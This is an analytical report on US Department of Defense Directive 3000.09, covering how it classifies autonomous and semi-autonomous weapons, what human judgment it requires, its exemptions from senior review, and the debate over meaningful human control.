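# Human Supervision Requirements for Autonomous Weapon Systems under Military Policy

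## Background: weapons that can select targets, and the people who answer for them

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets (use force against them) without further intervention by an operator. Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* treats it as arguably autonomous under the US definition.

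Defence ministries write supervision requirements for these weapons, setting out what people must decide, watch and be able to stop. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), issued by the US Department of Defense (which the government now also calls the Department of War). It does not ban autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed any, though they have said it may have to if its competitors do.

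It is hard to establish how far those competitors have gone. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition, or drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives on it. Ukrainian intelligence called the V2U autonomous, and it can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote that no one had fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone and that Russia had come closest, but later in the paper they describe Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. The V2U is probably best treated as a plausible but not yet proven example of a fully autonomous weapon.

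### The steps of an attack

US forces divide an attack into six steps, colloquially called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The table draws on the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, in the edition before the revision announced in the *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026). That edition sets out the chain for "dynamic" targets, which are identified too late to be included in the day's plan. Planned attacks follow essentially the same steps, with more time for each.

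| Step | What has to happen | What a machine can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors detect a possible target, following priorities that commanders have set | Sifting sensor data for objects of interest |
| Fix (identify) | Staff confirm what the object is and where it is, precisely enough to attack it | Recognising the type of object and computing its position |
| Track | Sensors keep hold of the target; if they lose it, staff return to an earlier step | Following a moving object, even after the radio link fails |
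| Target (select) | Staff choose the effect they want and the means, check the law of war, the no-strike list and likely harm to bystanders, and obtain approval | Ranking targets and matching weapons to them; in an autonomous weapon, the choice of target itself |
| Engage | An operator or the weapon applies force | Timing the shot and homing in |
| Assess | Staff judge whether the attack had the effect they wanted, and may plan another | Analysing images of the result |

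Software already does much of the early work. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command had left a lot of information unused because it had too few analysts, and that he favours using AI in target selection because it processes data quickly. According to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), US Central Command has since turned to AI tools to manage data for operations against Iran, where US forces hit more than 2,000 targets in roughly the first week. Every US regional command uses the Maven Smart System, a digital mission control platform, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Neither report is evidence that software chose any of those targets. Accounts of "AI targeting" often fail to distinguish managing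 data from selecting what to strike.

Militaries have two practical reasons to automate more of the targeting process. The first is to reduce labour. CSIS found that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single small drone occupies three to six people: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. The second is to depend less on the radio link. Most drones become useless when jamming, terrain or distance cuts them off from the pilot, so a drone that can recognise and follow its target alone is very useful. Automatic target recognition is now routine in Ukraine.

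Selection is the step that matters most for the rules, and it spans more than one row of the table. The Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. In Air Force doctrine, this happens partly at the fix step, where staff positively identify an object as worth attacking, and partly at the target step, where someone approves the attack. An officer who approves a target that software has found, identified and ranked is still selecting it in the directive's sense, although much of what the officer knows about the target came from the software.

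### Three classes of weapon

Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons by who selects the targets. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Within that limit, the system may search for and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and guide itself to the target. The class also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch. The reasoning is that the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the only objects in the seeker's view when it locks on are ones an operator chose.

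A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a whole type of target. A weapon sent to hunt for any tank of a given model selects its own targets, so it is no longer semi-autonomous. This distinction is harder to make when a formation scatters.

Once activated, an *autonomous weapon system* selects and engages targets without further human input. An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is a type designed to let operators intervene and end engagements before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon malfunctions.

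If the operator does nothing, a supervised autonomous weapon goes ahead with an attack, while a semi-autonomous weapon does not attack because no one has selected a target. However, the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does not require that anyone be able to call it back after launch. The human decision comes earlier, when the operator selects the target, and for a fire-and-forget missile it may be the last decision a person makes about the attack.

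According to the Congressional Research Service, the classes depend mainly on the operator's role, not on technical sophistication. A fairly simple weapon like the Harpy can therefore count as autonomous while a more sophisticated one does not. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine flew quadcopters against airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, these drones could adjust their flight path after losing the pilot's signal, use onboard computer vision to identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact. Operators still picked the final target groups on their screens, and that choice keeps such a weapon semi-autonomous under the US definitions.

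### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses different terms. The Congressional Research Service pairs "human in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, "human on the loop" with operator-supervised ones, and "human out of the loop" with full autonomy. These phrases are useful shorthand, but they do not appear in the directive's definitions and in several places match them only loosely.

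A semi-autonomous weapon needs an operator only to select the target or group of targets, and it may then work out the timing of its attack with no one watching. Describing that operator as "in the loop" wrongly suggests that a person approves every shot. "Out of the loop" understates the human role, because someone still decides to send the weapon and the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" for every class. The Pentagon counts supervised weapons as autonomous, although "on the loop" is often used to distinguish them from autonomous weapons.

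The phrases also don't distinguish what a machine can do from how a unit uses it. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, who can step in while the drone runs the whole mission. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator has to make the final decision to engage or abort, which puts a human *in* the loop. The same aircraft can fit either description, depending on its settings and procedures. The directive addresses this with a test of whether a weapon has any mode in which its users intend it to work autonomously.

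### Platforms, commanders and operators

A platform carries a weapon, and the weapon delivers the force. Aircraft, ships and ground vehicles are all platforms, whether a crew on board, a distant operator or software controls them. An autonomous platform does not necessarily carry an autonomous weapon. An unmanned aircraft may take off, navigate and land by itself but launch its missiles only after a person selects a target. A warship with a full crew may carry a gun that fires on incoming missiles without waiting for a human decision. A loitering munition is both platform and weapon, since the aircraft destroys itself in the attack.

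Bondar and Mande think this account leaves out the most important part. Writing for CSIS, they argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon system is functional, so it should cover the software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many drones at once, as well as the drone that carries the explosive. Their premise seems right, because the words "select and engage" do not specify a physical object. The definition they propose is less clear. It keeps the test of selecting and engaging without a human, but they then say it covers any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That is far wider, and it could include intelligence and planning tools whose output a person still has to approve.

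The Department of Defense glossary defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, so software cannot fill the role. The 2012 edition of the directive referred to "human operators" in a passage that the Federation of American Scientists quoted. The 2023 edition drops "human" from that passage, which changes little because an operator is a person by definition.

Commanders authorise force, but the directive places the same duty of care on those who authorise a weapon's use, those who direct it and those who operate it, under the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when a force may fight). In U.S. Air Force doctrine, targeting is a command function. For planned missions, the joint force commander approves the day's attacks. The air commander then delegates the authority to engage to the operators who carry them out, such as pilots, on terms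 their superiors set through the rules of engagement and any special instructions.

With a semi-autonomous weapon, the commander and the operator both influence the choice of target. An autonomous weapon removes the operator's part in that choice, so more of the responsibility rests on the commander's earlier decision to use that weapon in that place and for that long.

### What kind of rule Directive 3000.09 is

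A departmental directive is an order from the department's leaders to its organisations. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), which governs such documents, limits directives to setting policy, delegating authority and assigning responsibilities. It allows only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to sign them in nearly all cases. Directive 3000.09 binds the armed services, the Joint Staff, the commands that run operations and every other body in the department.

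The directive is Pentagon policy, not a statute or a treaty. The department can rewrite it but must by law report any changes to Congress. Pentagon rules for the public have to go into the Code of Federal Regulations instead, so the directive affects manufacturers mainly through what their military customers ask for.

In November 2012, Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first edition of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved the reissue of 25 January 2023. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the reissue left the core of the policy unchanged. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

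The directive came out in 2023 partly because of administrative deadlines. The department expects its offices to update or cancel each directive within ten years, and Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official then responsible for the policy, told reporters that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had driven the release, according to Breaking Defense. Administrative rules could also affect later editions. Department of War rules now limit a directive of this kind to 12 pages and bar procedures from it, while the 2023 text fills 24 pages and sets out a review process in detail. An edition in the new format would have to drop that process or move it into a separate document.

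### What falls outside it

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems from design through testing and fielding (making a weapon available for operational use) to employment, and it covers non-lethal as well as lethal force. The Department of Defense excludes:

- cyberspace capabilities, however autonomous
- unarmed platforms, with or without a crew
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator steers by hand, for instance by laser or wire
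- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

In the briefing that Breaking Defense covered, Horowitz added that the directive does not apply to early research ("science and technology" work) and does not prohibit developing any particular weapon.

The exclusion of unguided shells is easy to defend because they don't select targets. The exclusion of mines is odder, because a mine goes off without an operator deciding anything at that moment. The exclusions with the largest effect on the kill chain are those for unarmed platforms and for systems that are not weapons. The directive doesn't cover a surveillance drone that finds, identifies and tracks a vehicle entirely by itself, unless the drone also carries a missile.

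Planning software that puts a vehicle on a list of targets also appears to fall outside the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence authorisation bill would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change".

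## What US policy requires of commanders, operators and designers

Paragraph 1.2 of Directive 3000.09, headed "Policy", sets out the Department of Defense's main supervision requirements for the weapons the directive covers. That paragraph may change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days from June, or until early September, to issue an update. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one, so the January 2023 text is still the latest public version.

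Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy air-defence radars and sends a loitering munition to search a ten-by-ten-kilometre square of desert for 40 minutes. The munition dives on the first emitter whose signal matches an enemy radar, and no one can reach it by radio after launch. Because no person chooses which radar it attacks, this is an autonomous weapon, and senior officials would have to approve it before the Pentagon developed or fielded it.

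### Design and testing

Paragraph 1.2 begins by requiring that every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon be designed to let its commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The people who specify and build the weapon must therefore make that judgment possible. The clause does not specify when during an attack anyone has to exercise it.

A later part of the directive shows more clearly that judgment exercised during planning counts. Before a weapon enters formal development, reviewers must verify that its design allows this judgment in the "envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". In the desert example, the commander exercises judgment by finding out what else transmits in the area and who lives there, choosing the square and the 40 minutes, and deciding that the radars are worth attacking. The designers' job is to build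 a munition that keeps to those settings and behaves predictably enough for the commander to rely on them.

Testers then have to show that it does. The directive calls for rigorous checks of hardware and software and for realistic trials against "adaptive adversaries", or opponents who take countermeasures. Testers would have to fly the munition against decoys, jamming and crews who switch their radar off when they hear a drone, as well as against radars that keep transmitting.

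These measures must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected and is robust enough to minimise failures. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objects that this phrase is weaker than "ensure", the word used in the 2012 edition, and notes that it appears six times in the new text. The new wording does set a lower standard, although no test programme could have met the old one. The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

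### Limits on time and place

A weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other limits that match what its commander and operators intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or obtain more input from an operator before continuing. The munition in the example has no radio link and can't obtain that input, so it must end the engagement when the 40 minutes run out or the wind carries it over the boundary.

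The time limit exists because a decision to attack can go out of date. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, explained the equivalent clause in the 2012 edition. It said that even an attack on an authorised target could count as unintended if the facts changed significantly after the authorisation, for instance because the two sides had negotiated a cease-fire. A 40-minute limit caps how long the munition can go on attacking after a cease-fire, though it gives the munition no way to detect one.

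The 2012 edition limited only the timeframe. Human Rights Watch, otherwise critical of the 2023 text, welcomed the addition of geographic and other limits.

Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, drew a useful distinction between control that engineers build in beforehand and "finger on the button" control, which an operator exercises during the attack. They cited the stop-or-ask clause in the 2012 edition as an example of the second kind, and criticized the Pentagon for giving no guidance on when an operator should intervene. But the clause fits that category poorly, because it requires the weapon itself to stop or ask, and only when it cannot keep within its limits. It does not help an operator who has second thoughts while the weapon is working normally.

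### Interfaces, off switches and records

Operators need to know what a system will do before they activate it, so the directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand. The interface could, for example, clearly indicate which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

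Before launch, then, the operator of the desert munition should see the search area, the time limit, the seeker's status and an indication that the weapon will choose the target itself. The directive does not require this feedback to continue until impact.

Procedures for deactivating a weapon are not the same as the ability to recall it. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes systems that an operator can override, but is expressly not limited to them. The directive therefore does not go as far as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), which interprets the US standard as requiring commanders and operators to retain the ability to intervene in a system and override it when necessary.

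US policy comes closest to requiring a general off switch in the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, which apply to any AI in these weapons. One of them, "governable", calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems "that demonstrate unintended behavior". This constrains designers, but it doesn't cover a weapon that is working as intended when a commander changes plans. It also doesn't specify whether a person or the weapon's own software does the disengaging. A munition beyond radio contact could presumably comply only through an automatic cut-off.

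The technology and its data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that fits the harm an unintended engagement or outside interference could cause. Designers must also provide safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity in proportion to that harm. If the desert munition hit a civilian weather radar, investigators should be able to establish which library of signals it carried and why the radar matched. "Relevant personnel" need not include the operator, so a weapon that only its engineers can explain might still comply. In 2018 the United States acknowledged that the workings of AI systems were often opaque to their operators, and pointed to military research on making the systems explainable.

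### Training and lawful use

The armed services must set up training, doctrine and tactics for each weapon, and certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgment and use the weapon with care. They must also review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it. The US paper justifies these requirements by citing studies of accidents, including Patriot air-defence batteries shooting down friendly aircraft, which found that failures often resulted from operator error that better training could have prevented.

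The directive requires operators to be certified, but not commanders, who must have training available and understand the weapon. That seems backwards for a weapon like the desert munition, where the commander makes nearly all the important choices and the operator may do little more than enter settings and launch.

The directive requires commanders and operators to exercise care and to follow the law of war, the rules of engagement, applicable treaties and the weapon's safety rules. Combatant commanders must also use each weapon in ways consistent with its design, testing, operator training and approval. For example, a commander could not release a munition over a city based on tests conducted only over empty desert.

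The weapon itself does not have to understand the law. The US paper is clear that no one need program a machine to judge whether a target is a military objective, because people can make that judgment and then restrict the machine accordingly. It describes two ways of doing this:

- **By place.** A commander confines the weapon to an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex. Its use then resembles artillery fire on the same ground.
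- **By signature.** Designers build sensors that respond only to something peculiar to military objects, such as radio frequencies that civilian equipment generally does not emit.

A hundred square kilometres of desert is not a military objective, so the desert munition's legality depends in practice on how well its signature library distinguishes enemy radars from everything else that transmits there. A commander can judge that only from what engineers, testers and intelligence staff have reported.

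### No approval for each attack

None of these clauses requires a person to approve each attack. The United States said this at UN talks in 2018, describing the standard as "a deliberate decision to permit weapons" whose programming makes "decisions" about targeting. The decision to release an autonomous weapon may be the last one a person makes in an attack.

This is arguably nothing new. *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that people need enough information and time to judge an attack but do not have to supervise it as it happens. It gave the example of cruise missiles, which the launch crew need not monitor in flight. It added that the weapon's autonomy must have limits.

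The comparison works for timing but is weaker on what the person knows. A crew that sends a cruise missile to a set of coordinates knows which building it should hit, while the commander in the desert example knows only what kind of object the munition will hit and roughly where. That may be enough where nothing else in the area resembles a radar, but it makes the decision depend much more on the weapon's ability to recognise objects.

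### Why "appropriate" has no definition

Human Rights Watch's main complaint about the central phrase is that neither edition makes clear what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who determines it. The policy partly specifies who does. For weapons that need senior review, named officials must verify that the design allows appropriate judgment, but no one has a comparable duty to check a commander's judgment before each mission.

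American officials argue that no single level of human judgment would suit every weapon and setting. They made this argument as early as April 2016, at a Geneva meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms which cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The opening US statement, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (Meier, 2016), rejected "meaningful human control" as subjective and maintained that judgment was not limited to the moment of engagement. According to Just Security, the US mission to the UN also said that year that the US standard was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment changes with the environment.

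According to the 2018 paper, what is appropriate can differ between weapons, between war at sea and war on land, and even between functions of the same weapon. Sometimes less human involvement is better. The Phalanx gun, the Aegis system on warships and the Patriot battery can all hit incoming missiles far faster and more accurately than a human gunner could, so a rule that made a person aim or approve each shot might get the crew killed. The Lieber Institute similarly says that a counter-drone system under heavy attack may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition over a city.

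This is a good reason not to set one level of judgment for all weapons, but it doesn't justify omitting guidance on how to set the level for each. A standard can vary with the setting and still list what commanders must weigh, such as how long the weapon will search, how large the area is, how many civilians are in it and how the weapon might fail. It could also set a minimum for the riskiest uses. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, complained in 2016 that the United States had not shown how much judgment an individual attack required to be permissible.

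Without such a list, outsiders have trouble telling whether the Pentagon has breached its own standard. The defence bill Congress took up in 2026 would not help much, because it repeats the phrase without explaining it, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

### Judgment or control

Many states and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which would require more direct control over the weapon and each attack. At the treaty's April 2016 meeting, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) pressed for control over every individual attack. Human Rights Watch (2018) observed that nearly all states at the talks wanted to keep human control over force. Most used the word "control", a few preferred "judgment" or "intervention", and some added "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate" to stress that the control should not be illusory.

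In March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of meaningful human control or of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The US delegation still rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

The United States argues that control and judgment differ. An operator might control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise little judgment, approving its recommendations by reflex. Automation that takes control away from a person can also carry out that person's intentions better. The US paper's example is a system in Air Force jets that takes over from the pilot to prevent an imminent crash into the ground, then returns control once the danger has passed.

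Human Rights Watch answers that "control" is the better word because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. It criticises the Pentagon for deleting the word from several passages in 2023, including one on losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the deletions were for "technical accuracy", and that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. The deletion in the passage on unauthorised parties probably matters little, since the new text still requires protection against such parties "interfering with the operation of the system". The deletions matter more as evidence of what the Pentagon is unwilling to promise.

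The button-pressing example is a strong objection to control without judgment, which the word "meaningful" is meant to exclude. It does not show that judgment without control is enough. Suppose the commander in the desert example hears of a cease-fire ten minutes into the search and judges that the attack should stop, but has no way to stop it. Under the US standard, this can be acceptable if the commander weighed the risk beforehand. Someone who demands control over every attack would say the commander should not have released the weapon.

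Taken literally, that stricter position would rule out the desert munition and perhaps also defensive guns that must fire before anyone can consider each incoming missile. Human Rights Watch does not take the position that far. It would prohibit weapons that by their nature lack meaningful human control and autonomous weapons that target people, and would regulate the rest. It also accepts that lighter review of some defences against incoming attacks may be legitimate. The two camps are therefore closer on missile defence than you would expect from their slogans, and they disagree most about weapons that search for targets.

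### Writing the judgment down in advance

If a commander's judgment comes before launch, a record of it would help. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", which a commander would sign to govern an autonomous system during a period when no one can intervene. It is modelled on advance care directives, in which patients set out which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide. Devitt intends it for systems that act too fast for people to follow, systems so slow that attention drifts, and swarms too large for anyone to watch.

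The commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and operational staff. They would run the system through many scenarios in simulation, slowing down the fast ones and speeding up the slow ones until people could follow each decision. From this they would settle what the system may do and what should trigger each action. Devitt's list of contents includes:

- the system's capabilities and vulnerabilities
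- the terrain and weather it is fit for
- the missions and limits that the commander authorises
- the legal framework
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk
- which functions the manufacturer answers for and which the commander does
- safety procedures
- the records the system must keep for review afterwards

After launch, the system would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the document, act within its limits, and send a record when communications resume.

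This would supply much of what the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" lacks. For the desert munition, the document would name the radar types, list the civilian transmitters that staff had checked, give reasons for the 40 minutes and carry a signature. A reviewer could then ask whether the commander had judged well, not just whether the weapon's design had allowed good judgment. Devitt also insists that a commander who was given only partial information, to suit someone else's agenda, could not bear full moral responsibility, which gives the staff a reason to be thorough. The proposal is philosophical, and Devitt reports no trial of it with a real unit or weapon.

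The main difficulty is a situation that changes after launch, although some changes are easy to handle. If a radar truck drives out of the square, the munition can measure its own position and leave the truck alone. If sand degrades the seeker, a rule to break off when the signal falls below a set strength will work, provided that someone anticipated the problem.

Written rules would also settle some disputes that the Pentagon's definitions leave open. Just Security describes a swarm launched at a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is not clear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. A commander could specify in writing beforehand whether and how far the swarm may pursue them, though it would still have to distinguish those tanks from any others nearby.

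A cease-fire is much harder to handle. The document may well require the munition to stop if one begins, but a sensor that detects only radar cannot detect a cease-fire. Nor can it detect a field hospital if the enemy parks a radar beside one. In either case, the weapon attacks even though the commander intended the rule to be followed, because it receives no information showing that the rule applies.

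Unforeseen changes are another problem. Devitt concedes that medicine offers a warning, since much evidence shows that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few conversations go deep enough to cover what actually happens. Devitt replies that machines, unlike people, can be restricted to a small set of functions for which planning is feasible. But a machine also cannot revise or depart from what the commander authorised, whereas a doctor can at least notice that an outdated directive no longer fits the patient.

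Devitt acknowledges that getting an AI system to recognise when it is outside the conditions in which it can be trusted may be an intractable problem. In Devitt's example, a sensor identifies an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence. That figure means little if the enemy has put out cardboard wheels to fool the sensor, or if fog makes every vehicle look like a truck.

An advance control directive is therefore most useful for changes that planners can foresee and sensors can detect. A radio link or the time and area limits that paragraph 1.2 already requires are better protection against other changes. A commander concerned that a cease-fire might begin during the desert search would reduce the risk more by cutting the search from 40 minutes to ten than by adding more instructions.

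## Which weapons need senior approval, and how the review works

Senior Pentagon officials would have to approve the munition in the desert example twice, before formal development and again before fielding. A warship's Phalanx gun is also an autonomous weapon, but it needs neither approval. A flow chart in the Defense Department's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) shows why.

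Officials who propose a weapon check whether it is exempt from senior review. It is exempt if an earlier senior review already covers it, if the military intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon, or if it falls under one of three other exemptions, two for defensive weapons and one for non-lethal ones. Exempt weapons go ahead under the ordinary rules for buying weapons. All others go to senior review, and the military must not develop or field a weapon that is refused there.

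Exempt weapons skip only the senior review and must still satisfy the directive's rules on design, testing, training and legality. The directive also calls for a written record of why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 edition, annotated the new one line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). He likens the record to a box that programme staff must check, which makes it harder for a weapon to miss its review because nobody asked whether it needed one.

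### The four exemptions

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, presumably because a person selects their targets. If users intend a weapon to work autonomously in any of its modes, it counts as autonomous and loses this exemption, even if its crew nearly always uses a semi-autonomous mode. Scharre gives the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems as examples of weapons with several levels of autonomy. Both may still avoid senior review, because they can qualify for the next exemption.

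That exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend people against attacks that come too fast, or in too large a salvo, for a human gunner to handle. The weapon must provide local defence of an installation with people in it or a platform with a crew. It may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. The Defense Department's 2012 edition instead ruled out "selecting humans as targets", and Scharre reads the two phrases as equivalent. Both wordings allow the weapon to target an attacking aircraft with a crew aboard.

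Horowitz (2025) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the Pentagon's ordinary checks are enough for defences like the Phalanx gun, which have existed for decades. According to the paper, an operator normally controls the Phalanx directly and switches it to automatic when there are too many threats to track. The US Navy has used it since 1980, recently against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. The argument is persuasive for the Phalanx, but the exemption from senior review depends on what a weapon is for, not on its record. A new system with an untried machine-learning seeker would therefore also qualify if it did the same job.

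In 2023 the Pentagon extended this exemption to "networked defense", in which the weapon can be far from the people it protects. Scharre points out that under the old rule someone was always close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. Breaking Defense warned that if the network fails, a weapon with no supervisor on site may still fire. The directive requires a design that lets operators intervene, but does not specify what the weapon should do when they can't reach it. A weapon that stopped whenever it lost its link would be safer in a malfunction, but an enemy could then disable it by jamming the link.

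The 2023 edition also added an exemption for operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets. Scharre noticed that it leaves out the conditions about local defence and fast or massed attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "defending" can therefore be read very broadly, since almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be defending the drone. His example was a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon. If it wandered near a tank formation, it could fight the tanks without anyone having sought senior approval, even though the tanks have people inside. This exemption is the hardest to justify, because the rule is looser when the vehicle or vessel being defended has no one on board.

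The last exemption covers autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. The 2012 edition gave some forms of electronic attack as an example. These weapons need no supervising operator, and a mistaken attack with one will usually do much less harm than a mistaken explosion.

### Weapons that are hard to classify

The Pentagon defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what they are intended to do. A weapon that can choose its own targets, but whose users always choose them, therefore fits both definitions.

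Anduril's Altius drone appears to qualify for the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. Just Security treats it as semi-autonomous because the operator must consent to each attack. The exemption depends on which modes the Pentagon intends to use. If the drone had a setting for attacks without consent, and the Pentagon bought it intending to use that setting, it would need senior review even if no unit had yet switched the setting on. If the software could attack without consent but the Pentagon never meant to allow it, the drone would probably be exempt.

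The second version depends on people keeping to the intended use. The directive makes combatant commanders responsible for this, and forbids them, without approval, to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. Even so, a change of settings could make an exempt weapon need review without changing how it looks.

Early versions of the Switchblade 600, another American loitering munition, are easier to classify. According to Just Security, they could keep chasing a target after losing their data link, but operators flew them until the final dive. Losing the link did not make them autonomous, because the operator had already selected the target.

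The Israeli Harpy is also fairly easy to classify, because no operator selects the particular radar it hits. If the United States proposed a similar weapon today, it would need both approvals, because it does not defend anything and, although its targets are equipment, it uses kinetic force.

It is unclear whether the Turkish Kargu-2 has attacked autonomously. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the drone's possible autonomous use against logistics convoys and retreating forces in Libya's civil war. According to Just Security, the drones attacked without a data connection to their operators, which led some analysts to call them fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this, saying that a human operator carries out precision strikes from start to finish.

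Whether the Kargu-2 drones attacked autonomously depends on whether an operator had selected those convoys and soldiers before the drones lost contact. The missing data connection does not settle this, because a fire-and-forget missile has none either. Without evidence about who selected the targets, the Kargu-2 is only a possible case of autonomous attack. If the drones did choose among retreating soldiers themselves, an American equivalent would need senior review, since none of the exemptions covers autonomous attacks on people.

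If a tank formation scatters before a swarm arrives, the definition of a "specific target group" leaves it unclear whether the tanks still qualify, even though the facts are clear. Scharre considers this definition the most significant clarification in the 2023 edition because the term had caused considerable confusion. Just Security objects that the definition still does not specify how tightly bounded a group must be.

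If the tanks can drive at 30 kilometres an hour, then twenty minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft spots them, each could be anywhere within ten kilometres of its old position, an area of more than 300 square kilometres. The directive's rule for missiles that lock on after launch offers some guidance, because it depends on the seeker detecting only targets that an operator selected. If the aircraft has followed every tank and passes the swarm their new positions, the operator's selection still applies. If the swarm searches 300 square kilometres for anything that looks like that model of tank, it is attacking a type of target rather than a specific group.

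The Pentagon also has to classify the swarm years before any such mission. A developer who intends it to hunt scattered formations should seek senior review from the start. If the Pentagon fielded the swarm as semi-autonomous, the unit using it should call off the attack or have an operator select the tanks again. Just Security adds that if the swarm hunted the tanks anyway and broke the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

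### Whether targeting software is a weapon

In all of these cases, the system being classified is a munition or a drone. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should also classify the "orchestration" software that directs them. Bondar and Mande expect this software eventually to make decisions across the whole attack, from detection to the choice of weapon. If the Pentagon reviewed only the drones, it would then miss the software that makes the decision to strike.

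CSIS's main example is Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Delta keeps track of them, helps tell friend from foe, and carries live video with AI analysis. This is good evidence that modern forces depend on such software, but weaker evidence that the software is a weapon, because these functions help people choose targets and CSIS does not show Delta attacking anything without human involvement.

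The current text also covers more than Bondar and Mande say it does. An operator is by definition a person, so a target picked by software is not one "selected by an operator". If software sends a missile at a target that no person selected, the missile and the software together are an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon already treats Aegis, in which computers connect radars to launchers, as a single weapon system. But if the Pentagon bought the software and the missile separately, one office could say that its software is not a weapon, and the other that its missile always has an operator. Adding a sentence that requires reviewers to consider the combination would close that gap without a new definition.

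CSIS's wider version, which covers anything whose actions can lead to a kill, would be hard to administer. Reviewers judge a weapon against a stated mission, environment and set of targets. Orchestration software connects to many weapons and can change often, so senior officials would have to review it constantly or approve it in terms so broad that the approval would mean little.

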